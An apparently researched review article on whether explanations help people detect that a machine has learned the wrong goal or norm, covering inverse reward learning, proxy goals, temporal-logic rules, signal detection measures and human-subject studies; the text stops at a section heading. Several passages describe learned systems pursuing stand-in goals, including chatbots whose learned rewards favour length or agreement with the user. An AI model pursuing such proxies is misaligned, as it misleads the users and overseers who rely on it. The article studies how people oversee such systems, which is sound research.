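# Do Explanations Help People Notice That a Machine Has Learned the Wrong Goal or Norm? Evidence from Human-Subject Studies

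## How a machine learns the wrong goal or norm, and what explanations are meant to do about it

Machines increasingly learn what to do from people's examples and reactions rather than from a programmer's instructions. A household robot may copy a demonstration, a driving system may learn from recorded journeys, and developers may train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. A learned objective is the goal, reward function or set of rules that a machine infers from such data or feedback and acts on. A mistaken objective is a learned objective that leads to behaviour the people concerned did not want. It can stay hidden for a long time, because the machine may behave well in every situation that its teachers thought to show it.

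A common hope is that explanations will reveal such mistakes. In the broad sense, an explanation is any information a person receives about why a machine acts as it does or what it pursues. The idea is that people who are shown the learned objective will see what is wrong with it and have it fixed, but whether they do depends on the people as well as the machine.

### Inferring a goal from examples

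A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) starts in a state, takes an action, reaches a new state and receives a reward. The agent's policy maps states to actions, and learning means finding the policy that earns the most total reward over time.

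Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward function. For complicated tasks that is hard to do well, so inverse reinforcement learning runs the process backwards: it starts from behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this requires an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The usual one is that people mostly choose the better option, with some noise. Suppose a person ranks two recorded drives, A and B. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use a standard formula for the chance that A comes out on top:

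P(A above B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

Here R(A) is the total reward along drive A, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better drive. When β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β = 1 they pick a drive that is better by two points about 88 per cent of the time. The algorithm searches for reward functions that make the person's actual rankings likely.

Usually there are several. Mahmud and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a person crossing the road with dogs. Dogs rarely go out alone, so the recordings happen to contain no lone dog. At least four reward functions then fit, each with the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded scene:

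| The car gets reward for stopping for | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrians | yes | yes | no | no |
| pedestrians with dogs | yes | no | no | no |
| pedestrians or dogs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| all objects | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The designers intended the rule in the third row. The recordings are all consistent with the rule in the second row, but a car that has learned that rule may not stop for a dog that has slipped its lead.

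More recordings from the same streets do not settle which goal is the right one. When Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of recorded trajectories from 2 to 2,048 in simulation, a simple learner's accuracy on new situations stopped improving at 128 trajectories, and a neural network's at 1,024. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), several reward functions can remain consistent with the data even when the data are infinite. Often this does no harm, since all the candidates may recommend the same conduct in every situation the machine will actually face. It matters when they recommend different conduct, as they do when the machine meets the lone dog.

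Another difficulty is that when examples fail to reflect something the teacher cares about, they look the same as if the teacher were indifferent to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the teacher does not care about the laptop or they had too much else to attend to. In the paper's model, each feature has a weight θ (how much the person cares about it) and an attention level β (how consistently the demonstrations reflect that care), and only their product affects behaviour. When β is near zero, every value of θ predicts the same demonstrations.

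The assumption about human behaviour also introduces errors. Skalse and Abate note that most methods treat people as roughly optimal, risk-neutral planners, which they are not. They doubt that any model of human choice will ever be free of such errors.

### Norms, and a language for writing them down

Among other things, people want machines to follow norms, which are rules of conduct that members of a group follow and expect others to follow. A newcomer can learn these by watching. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that start with 68 candidate rules, some prohibitions and some obligations. Each agent raises the probability of a rule whenever the others' behaviour would be more likely if they were obeying it. For example, seeing an agent walk past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory is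 evidence for a rule against taking them.

With five norms in force, the learner adopted 83 per cent of them, but only 32 per cent of the rules it adopted were among the five. The second figure understates how well it learned, because some of the surplus rules restated a true one with a different threshold. Others had no basis. For instance, the learner inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the other agents cleaned the river regularly and it had almost never observed anyone moving in that condition.

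Norms often concern order and time (pay before you leave, clean up eventually), and a reward function that scores one moment at a time expresses them poorly. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. The version most common in this research, linear temporal logic, describes a sequence of moments with four operators:

- G φ: φ is true now and at every later moment ("always").
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later moment ("eventually").
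- X φ: φ is true at the next moment.
- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

Two signs from ordinary logic complete the kit for present purposes, ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and".

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, apply a variant of this language to a robot that goes shopping. Its owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, though nothing physically prevents it from walking out without paying. It has two rules:

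(1) ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

(2) ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

In English, rule 1 is "For each object, it is always the case that the robot does not leave while holding the object without having bought it," and rule 2 is "For each object, the robot eventually leaves while holding it." The ⟨o⟩ in front means that violations count once per object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. Rule 1 has priority 1 and rule 2 has priority 0, and satisfying a lower-priority rule can never make up for breaking a higher-priority one. The robot therefore picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. This breaks rule 2 once, because the robot leaves without the watch. Buying the watch and leaving the glasses would have been equally good.

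This robot's designers gave it its rules, but a machine can also infer such formulas. It searches for one that the observed behaviour satisfies better than random behaviour would, favouring short formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tried this on two toy problems. In one, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, with a 1 per cent chance of success at each attempt. When the search used only the states, it returned "always false", a rule that nobody could satisfy, in 18 of 20 runs. When it used the agent's actions instead, it found the true rule every time. In the other problem, a vacuum-cleaning robot, the true formula was never among the best results, because a simpler one fitted the same behaviour at least as well. These small tests of an early method illustrate that a rule in precise notation may be as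 poorly supported by the examples as any other guess.

### Four ways to get the shopping rules wrong

Suppose the shopping robot had learned its rules by watching customers. Small changes to the formulas can produce four kinds of mistake.

A machine may fail to learn a rule. Without rule 1, the robot leaves with both items, and paying for them makes no difference to its score. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan observed this in a simulation where farmers owed apples to the agents who cleaned the river but had to run after them to pay. The farmers often failed to pay, and the learner tended to infer that the duty did not exist. Its average confidence in the rule was only 0.4 at the end.

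A rule may also be too wide or too narrow. Without "¬bought(o)", rule 1 forbids the robot to leave holding anything, even things it has paid for, so it comes home empty-handed. If the rule covers only glasses, the robot buys the glasses and steals the watch. Current language models make similar mistakes. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, where a red cross marked anyone who broke it. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hypothesised that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised the hypothesis only after it was penalised for one of its own moves. Most of the difficulty lies in finding out the norm rather than obeying it. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 44.0 per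 cent of episodes, and in 90.7 per cent when the experimenters told it the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3 per cent without being told.

A robot can learn the right rules but rank them in the wrong order. If the shopping robot ranks getting both items above not stealing, it picks up both, buys one to limit the number of thefts, and leaves with both. This mistake is especially hard to catch if the customers it learned from could always afford what they wanted, because either order would have led them to behave the same way. When the human in Kasenberg and colleagues' sample dialogue asks the robot for its rules, it lists the two without saying which comes first, so a robot with the wrong order would give the same answer as one with the right order.

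Finally, the machine may learn a stand-in feature in place of the real one. Suppose the cashiers in the examples put every sold item in a bag, and the robot learns "bagged" instead of "bought". The two rules agree in that shop, but in a shop with free bags by the door, the robot can bag the watch and leave without paying. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that leads to similar behaviour in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

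People who inspect a program can also miss that it relies on a stand-in. In the video game Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a learning program can do well by watching the paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that such programs do this, and that their play gets worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. Yet a picture highlighting the parts of the screen that influenced the program marks the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a program that had learned the game properly. Chatbots can learn stand-ins too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people choosing between answers favour long ones and ones that match the user's beliefs, so a reward function learned from those choices can reward length or agreement instead of quality.

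### What people see, and what they are supposed to do with it

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents of this kind and sorts them by whether the explanation covers a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or a single action. Researchers have tested six main kinds of explanation on people.

- Rule lists give the learned rules themselves, as formulas or in plain English.
- Justifications defend an action by citing a rule or value that it served ("I left the watch because I could not pay for it").
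- Reward summaries state which features raise or lower the reward, and often by how much.
- Policy summaries are selections of video clips or states meant to show how an agent generally behaves.
- Highlighted inputs mark the parts of an image, or the items in a description, that most affected a decision.
- Contrasts with an alternative plan describe what else the machine could have done and why that would have been worse.

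In practice, one system can give several kinds of explanation. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot, whose dialogues 89 people rated for clarity and trust, produces a rule list, justifications and contrasts in turn. These don't all carry the same information. A contrast can reveal the swapped priorities that the rule list doesn't show, provided that someone asks about the right alternative. Researchers are still developing policy summaries. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a new kind, for teams of agents, on 20 people. They answered questions about the team's coordination better with this summary than with a chart of each agent's likely tasks.

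Mahmud and colleagues describe how an explanation could reveal a mistake before it does damage. In their example, a tester asks a car why it assigns a particular reward when a person with dogs is crossing. If the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, the explanation shows a low weight on "dogs", and the tester can work out that a lone dog is in danger, even though no recording contains one. The tester's verdicts are then used to repair the reward function. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester can reason about rewards, but they did not test this with people, since their five test domains were simulations without human participants.

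Put generally, the argument for explanations as a safeguard against mistaken objectives has five premises:

1. People can read the explanation, whether it is a formula, a table of weights or a set of clips.
2. They can work out from it what the machine pursues, including in situations that the explanation does not show.
3. They notice where that departs from what is wanted.
4. They adjust their trust accordingly, relying less on a machine with a mistaken objective and no less on a sound one.
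5. They correct the mistake, so that the learned objective itself changes.

A person can manage one step and fail the next. Someone may read both shopping rules easily but not see that their order determines whether the robot steals, or may see this but not think of a day when the money runs short. Even if four in five people managed each step, and success at one step did not affect the chance of success at the next, only about one in three would manage all five.

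That arithmetic is too pessimistic in some settings. A developer with many testers may need only one of them to spot the fault, and an observer who sees the robot pocket a watch doesn't need formulas. In other settings it is too optimistic, because it treats a failure as only a missed chance, when a person who finds an explanation sensible and overlooks the mistake may end up trusting the machine more than before. The argument also assumes that the explanation is accurate, which the highlighted paddles in Pong show is not always the case.

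## What counts as detecting a mistake, and how studies measure it

A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation helped has to decide what to measure. Experiments with people report seven main outcomes. For the shopping robot, they might look like this:

| Outcome | What a researcher could ask or observe |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Do people agree that they understand how the robot decides? |
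| Prediction | Can they say what it will do in a shop they have not seen? |
| Naming the goal | Can they say what it pursues, and which rule comes first? |
| Rejection | Do they turn down a robot that would steal and approve one that would not? |
| Trust | How much do they say they would trust it with their shopping? |
| Reliance | Do they send it to the shop without checking on it? |
| Correction | Do they change its rules so that it stops stealing? |

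Detecting a mistaken objective means rejecting it, and measuring how well people do this requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of mistaken objectives (or faulty agents) that people reject. The false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they reject. The other six outcomes may accompany detection, but none guarantees it.

### How the outcomes come apart

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured felt understanding, prediction and naming in the same 200 people. Participants saw line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. Coloured highlighting showed which part of the chart had supposedly driven the decision. Each person practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. The AI always followed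 its rule, but the highlighting was fully accurate for only one of four groups. For the others, it overlapped the decisive stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. All four groups saw highlighting, and participants were asked to predict the AI's answers, not to look for faults.

With accurate highlighting, people correctly predicted 69.0 per cent of the AI's answers. With 55 per cent overlap, they predicted 52.5 per cent, when guessing would give 50. In the accurate group, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37 per cent still agreed in the 55 per cent group, even though its predictions were barely better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations were modestly related to how well they predicted when the highlighting was accurate (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43) and mostly unrelated when it was not. Self-ratings were therefore least informative for people with misleading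 explanations.

Predicting the answers and naming the rule also gave different results. In the accurate group, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of them could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In the group with 85 per cent overlap, slightly more people named the rule (17 of 51, against 14 of 51 in the accurate group), even though the average prediction score was lower, at 62.5 per cent. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Baer and colleagues point out that a pattern in a line chart is hard to put into words, so some people who named the wrong rule may have understood more than they could express.

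A person can even pass a test of behaviour because of the situations that the researcher happened to choose. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests of whether someone understands a reward function, as part of a plan for an experiment that they had not yet run:

- People describe in their own words which features matter to the robot and how much.
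- They pick the relevant features from a list and give each a weight.
- They choose the best of several recorded behaviours.
- They demonstrate the best behaviour themselves.

For the description and the list, the score is the number of features and rankings that the person's answer shares with the robot's reward function, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a robot gets points for paying and for bringing items home, with paying weighted more heavily. Someone who identifies both features but ranks them in the wrong order scores 0.5, because the two features match but the two opposite rankings bring the total to four entries. For the recorded behaviours, the score is the proportion of correct choices. For the demonstration, it is the reward that the person's demonstration would earn, divided by the highest reward possible.

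If the robot can afford everything in every test shop, the person with the reversed ranking gets full marks on both behavioural tests. Sanneman and Shah also suggested adding the four scores together, which would give this person three points out of four despite having misunderstood the one thing that decides whether the robot steals.

All four tests concern what the machine pursues, not whether people want it to pursue that. Someone might fully understand that a robot prioritizes getting the items over paying and see nothing wrong with that. Someone else might reject the same robot because it moves too fast, and be counted as detecting a mistake they never noticed.

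Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers for relying on ratings of confidence or understanding, which measure opinions and can vary with a question's wording. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation and keeping ratings as a complement. Their tasks for finding faults include predicting the agent's next action, picking its goal from several candidates, predicting its next sub-goal, and identifying what would have to change for it to act differently. Each has drawbacks. A prediction of the next action is easy to check but reveals little, because an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal. Picking the goal tests understanding over a longer stretch of behaviour, but researchers must train a separate agent for each candidate.

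Asking people to pick the goal is also a poor test of any explanation that contains the answer, as Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge. A rule list is the clearest case, since a person could pass by copying it out. Validation is a fairer test of a rule list. Participants judge whether obeying a rule would always produce what people want, which requires them to work out the consequences themselves.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. An owner who is ill in bed may distrust the shopping robot and send it out anyway. Overreliance means accepting a system's output or behaviour when it is wrong, and people can do this with or without much trust. Correction differs from both. An owner who sees the robot pocket a watch and orders it to put the watch back has corrected one action, but may not have changed the rule that led to the theft. Another owner may notice nothing wrong and edit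 a sound rule so that the robot can no longer leave the shop with anything. A study that counts edits would record this as a correction too.

### Ability and willingness to reject: a worked example

Rejection rates can mislead unless researchers separately measure how well people tell good objectives from bad ones and how readily they reject any objective. In a hypothetical study, two groups of reviewers each judge the same 100 mistaken and 100 sound objectives, but only one group sees explanations.

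| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken objectives rejected (detection rate) | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Sound objectives rejected (false alarm rate) | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| All objectives accepted | 65% | 81% |
| Correct verdicts (accuracy) | 65% | 61% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Response criterion, c | 0.42 | 0.96 |

With explanations, detection fell from 50 to 30 per cent and accuracy fell slightly, although acceptance alone would suggest that the explanations had persuaded people. The last two rows suggest that the fall in detection had a cause other than reviewers becoming worse at spotting mistakes.

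Those rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions based on uncertain evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains that the theory assumes evidence varies in strength and people choose a cut-off. In this example, every objective seems wrong to a reviewer to some degree. Mistaken objectives seem more wrong on average, but some sound objectives seem worse than some mistaken ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages for mistaken and sound objectives, in standard deviations (a measure of spread). It is zero for someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart. The response criterion, c, is how wrong an objective has to seem before the reviewer rejects it. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the averages, and positive when the reviewer requires stronger evidence.

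The formulas use a function z, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Without explanations, z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.20) = −0.842, so d′ = 0.84 and c = 0.42. With explanations, z(0.30) = −0.524 and z(0.08) = −1.405, so d′ = 0.88 and c = 0.96. With 200 judgements per group, chance could easily produce this difference in d′. In this example, explanations barely changed reviewers' ability to tell sound objectives from mistaken ones, but made them more willing to accept both. If the reviewers with explanations had still rejected 20 of the sound objectives, the same d′ would have led them to reject about 52 of the mistaken ones.

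Accepting objectives more readily can be worthwhile. Here it means wrongly rejecting 12 fewer sound objectives but accepting 20 more mistaken ones. That is an improvement only if wrongly rejecting a sound objective does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as accepting a mistaken one. This may be true for a film recommender, but it is hard to imagine for a robot that steals.

The calculation assumes that both kinds of objective produce bell curves of the same width. A researcher who instead subtracted the false alarm rate from the detection rate would get 30 points without explanations and 22 with them, and would conclude that ability had fallen. Wixted replies that subtraction also relies on a theory, usually that people either receive a signal or don't. A single pair of rates isn't enough to determine which theory is right. Researchers can learn more by collecting confidence ratings,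 which show how the two rates change together as the cut-off moves. They can also show people two objectives at once and ask which is mistaken, which requires no cut-off. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, suggest a similar format for written rules, in which people pick the valid set from several.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the same theory to study people who oversee AI. They want it to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and note that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count errors. The same difficulty arises with norms. If members of a group disagree about whether borrowing without asking is acceptable, a participant who approves a robot that does so may simply disagree with the experimenter, and recording this as a missed fault would be odd.

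### Why the mix of agents and the instructions matter

Many experiments contain only agents that work properly, so they cannot measure whether people detect mistakes. If the invented reviewers had seen only the 100 sound objectives, their correct verdicts would have risen from 80 to 92, and the explanations would have looked like a clear success. The data would not have included the 20 additional mistaken objectives that they accepted. An explanation that persuaded everyone to accept everything would get a perfect score in such a study. Similarly, in a study containing only faulty agents, a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

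Even when a study includes both mistaken and correct objectives, their proportions affect accuracy. Suppose that only 5 in every 100 objectives are mistaken and the reviewers behave as before. Explanations then raise accuracy from 78.5 to 88.9 per cent, even though reviewers still catch fewer of the mistakes with them. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report what share of the objectives were mistaken.

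Instructions can also change the result. According to Wixted, people's cut-offs depend on what experimenters tell them and on what they gain or lose by each answer. Suppose the reviewers with explanations are told that half the objectives are mistaken, and they move to a neutral cut-off in response. With the same d′ of 0.88, they would reject 67 mistaken objectives and 33 sound ones. They would detect more than twice as many mistakes as before without being any better at telling mistaken objectives from sound ones.

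Telling people that a fault exists also changes their task. Someone who knows that one of the shopping robot's two rules is wrong only has to decide which, and would be right half the time by guessing. A user who reads "I left the watch because I could not pay for it" during an ordinary day has to think of looking for a fault. A study that warns participants is a reasonable model of an audit, because auditors know they are supposed to look for faults, but it will tend to overstate how often ordinary users notice them. Even without an explicit warning, a researcher who asks participants to judge every objective hints that some should be rejected.

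### Two definitions of unwarranted confidence

Unwarranted confidence is confidence in a system, or in one's own understanding of it, that exceeds what the facts support. To measure it, researchers need something more specific, and two definitions are useful:

- High confidence in wrong answers. People give a wrong answer about the machine and say that they are sure of it.
- Extra acceptance of mistaken objectives. People who receive explanations accept more mistaken objectives than a comparable group without explanations.

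High confidence in wrong answers is fairly easy to measure, since it requires only a known right answer and a confidence rating. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to identify an agent's goal. Those who had read a description of the agent's next action gave 48 "very confident" answers, of which 20.8 per cent were right, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Such a figure can't establish that the explanation produced the confidence, as people may have been just as sure without it. It helps to compare confidence in wrong answers with confidence in right ones. In Siu and colleagues' experiment with written rules, the two were almost the same.

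Extra acceptance measures how much explanations cause people to accept mistaken objectives, provided that researchers assign people to the groups at random. In the invented example it is 20 percentage points, because reviewers accepted 50 of the mistaken objectives without explanations and 70 with them. Calculating it requires both a group without explanations and objectives that really are mistaken. It doesn't measure how sure people felt. Some of the 20 extra acceptances may have come from reviewers who were tired of reading and clicked "accept".

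The same explanations can seem helpful under one definition and harmful under another. Suppose reviewers without explanations accept 50 of 100 mistaken objectives and feel sure about 10 of those 50, while reviewers with explanations accept only 30 but feel sure about 25 of them. Extra acceptance is negative, so by that definition the explanations helped. But confident errors rose from 10 to 25, and people are less likely to check decisions they feel sure about.

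Trust calibration is the degree to which trust rises and falls with how good the system is. Poor calibration differs from both definitions because it can mean too little trust as well as too much. For example, someone who distrusts every robot equally has poorly calibrated trust but no unwarranted confidence.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most research on explanations involves no participants. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone other than the authors. Three cited social science to support the claim, but none of the three used those findings in its method.

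User studies are more common in research on explaining agents that learn from reward. Towers and colleagues report that Milani, Topin and colleagues (2024) found them in 16 of 74 papers (22 per cent). Saulières (2025) reviewed a more recent collection and found them in 55 of 238 (23 per cent). The proportion has barely changed, though the two surveys chose their papers differently.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested a method on people.

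This figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed by words such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues accept that their search may have missed papers, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the error may be somewhat larger than that. It used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Eleven per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test whether the explanation was faithful to the model. The researchers checked a sample of 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. They left out conferences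 on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

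These counts include user studies of any kind, and many of those studies would not show whether people can detect a mistake. Suh and colleagues report that in many of the 128 papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

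## Whether people can tell what a written rule allows

People can find a mistake in a list of learned rules only if they understand the rules, which takes more than knowing the symbols. Someone may know that G means "always" and be able to judge whether a robot broke a rule on one shopping trip, yet not see that the same rule would let it steal on another. In the few studies that have tested how well people read formal rules, participants usually recognised the symbols and could often judge whether a single sequence of events followed a rule, but they did much worse at working out everything a rule allowed.

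### Checking one path and validating a rule

A reader checks one behaviour against a rule by going through the behaviour moment by moment and looking for a violation. Validating the rule itself is harder because the reader has to consider every behaviour it permits, including ones nobody has described. A single bad behaviour among these makes the rule invalid, so finding a good one proves very little.

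A robot on a small grid can step up, down, left or right, or stand still, on each turn. It wins by reaching a flag and loses if it enters the square of a guard, who never moves.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | empty | empty | empty |
| Bottom row | robot | guard | flag |

The main experiments on validation use signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic with time limits. F[0,4] means "at some moment within the next four moves", and G[0,4] means "at every moment within the next four moves". Here are three rules that look much alike:

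| Rule | In English | Routes to the flag that it permits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,4] flag | Reach the flag within four moves | 12, of which 11 cross the guard's square | Invalid: the robot can lose |
| F[0,4] flag ∧ G[0,4] ¬guard | Reach the flag within four moves and never enter the guard's square | 1 | Valid |
| F[0,3] flag ∧ G[0,3] ¬guard | The same, within three moves | 0 | Invalid: no plan can satisfy it |

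The rule "F[0,4] flag" allows the robot to go up, right, right and down, and win, but it also allows the robot to walk straight through the guard and lose. To validate the rule, a reader has to think of the path through the guard, although the rule doesn't mention a guard. A reader who thinks only of the winning path will approve a rule under which 11 of the 12 routes lose.

On a larger grid, nobody can list all the routes. A 30-move game with five choices per move has up to 5³⁰ routes, nearly a billion trillion, so the reader has to reason about whole groups of routes at once.

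### Two experiments with capture the flag

In 2023 Siu and colleagues tested whether 62 adults could tell what a written rule allows. In each problem, a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players on the map, who stood still. Participants saw a map and a rule for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers: the rule guarantees that blue wins, no plan can satisfy the rule, or the rule allows blue to lose. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Half the rules were invalid, and the answer options made clear that a rule could be.

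Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Everyone received an explanation of the notation and practised with feedback before starting.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33 per cent. Because half the rules were valid, someone who called every rule valid would have scored about 50 per cent.

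The average combines two opposite results. People were right much more often than wrong when the rule was valid, but the reverse was true when the rule allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a rule acceptable whether or not it is. They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

The same pattern could also arise if people search for a losing path, fail to find one and answer "valid". Better instructions might help people who stop when they find a winning plan, but they would do little for people who know to look for a losing path and can't find one. Siu and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity and response criterion separately, so it is unclear how far people leaned towards answering "valid" and how far they could not tell the rules apart.

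Part of the experiment tested whether the notation caused participants' errors. Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, and several said it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. But their accuracy did not reliably differ between formats, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Accuracy also did not reliably depend on how long or deeply nested a rule was, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complicated rules.

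Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the rank correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied a good deal among the experts. The experts were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Thirteen experts are too few to say much about experts in general, but if the pattern holds, a manager could not use an expert's confidence to decide which verdicts to check again.

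Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people search for example paths before judging a rule. They recruited 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. A blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player, and participants judged each of ten rules as valid or invalid. One group only gave verdicts. Another had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same with software that rejected any path that broke the rule. Four more people explained their reasoning aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately.

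| Group | People | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 17 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 18 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 16 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent. Every group did better than guessing, and no group did reliably better than another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of drawing paths with feedback between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 16. The averages also leave out eight people who gave up, for example by spending less than a minute on each question. Excluding them is reasonable for testing a teaching method, but less so for estimating how real reviewers would perform, since some of them also give up.

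The rise from 45 to 65 per cent does not show that people had become better at the task. The later experiment offered two answers instead of three, so guessing would give 50 per cent rather than 33. Its scoring was also more forgiving. A person who rejected a rule because they thought no plan could satisfy it, when in fact it allowed blue to lose, got no credit in the earlier experiment but would have been marked right in the later one. The games, the practice material and the length of the rules (43 to 97 symbols, against 17 to 49) also differed, and the earlier average includes everyone who finished.

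In the later experiment, a rule's validity no longer predicted whether people judged it correctly, so the affirmation bias did not clearly recur. The design may have suppressed the bias among people who drew paths, because answering "valid" required three drawings and "invalid" only one, which gave anyone in a hurry a reason to reject. That can't explain the result in the group that drew nothing, but the groups were so small that the bias could have gone undetected. The evidence that people lean towards approving temporal-logic rules comes mainly from one experiment.

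When no software checked the paths, 34 per cent broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. As expected, correct verdicts on valid rules tended to come with paths that obeyed the rule, but for invalid rules, wrong verdicts came with such paths more often than correct ones did.

One likely explanation is that the two verdicts required people to draw different kinds of path. To call an invalid rule valid, a person had to draw winning paths, and an invalid rule may permit many of those. They could understand the rule well enough to follow it three times and never meet the exception. To reject the rule, a person had to draw a losing path, and it is easy to mistakenly draw one that the rule forbids. If so, some of the correct rejections rested on a misreading, and the accuracy figure overstates how well people understood the rules. Being able to follow a rule would also be a poor sign of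 being able to find what is wrong with it. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and was trying to get caught.

### Trained readers make predictable mistakes

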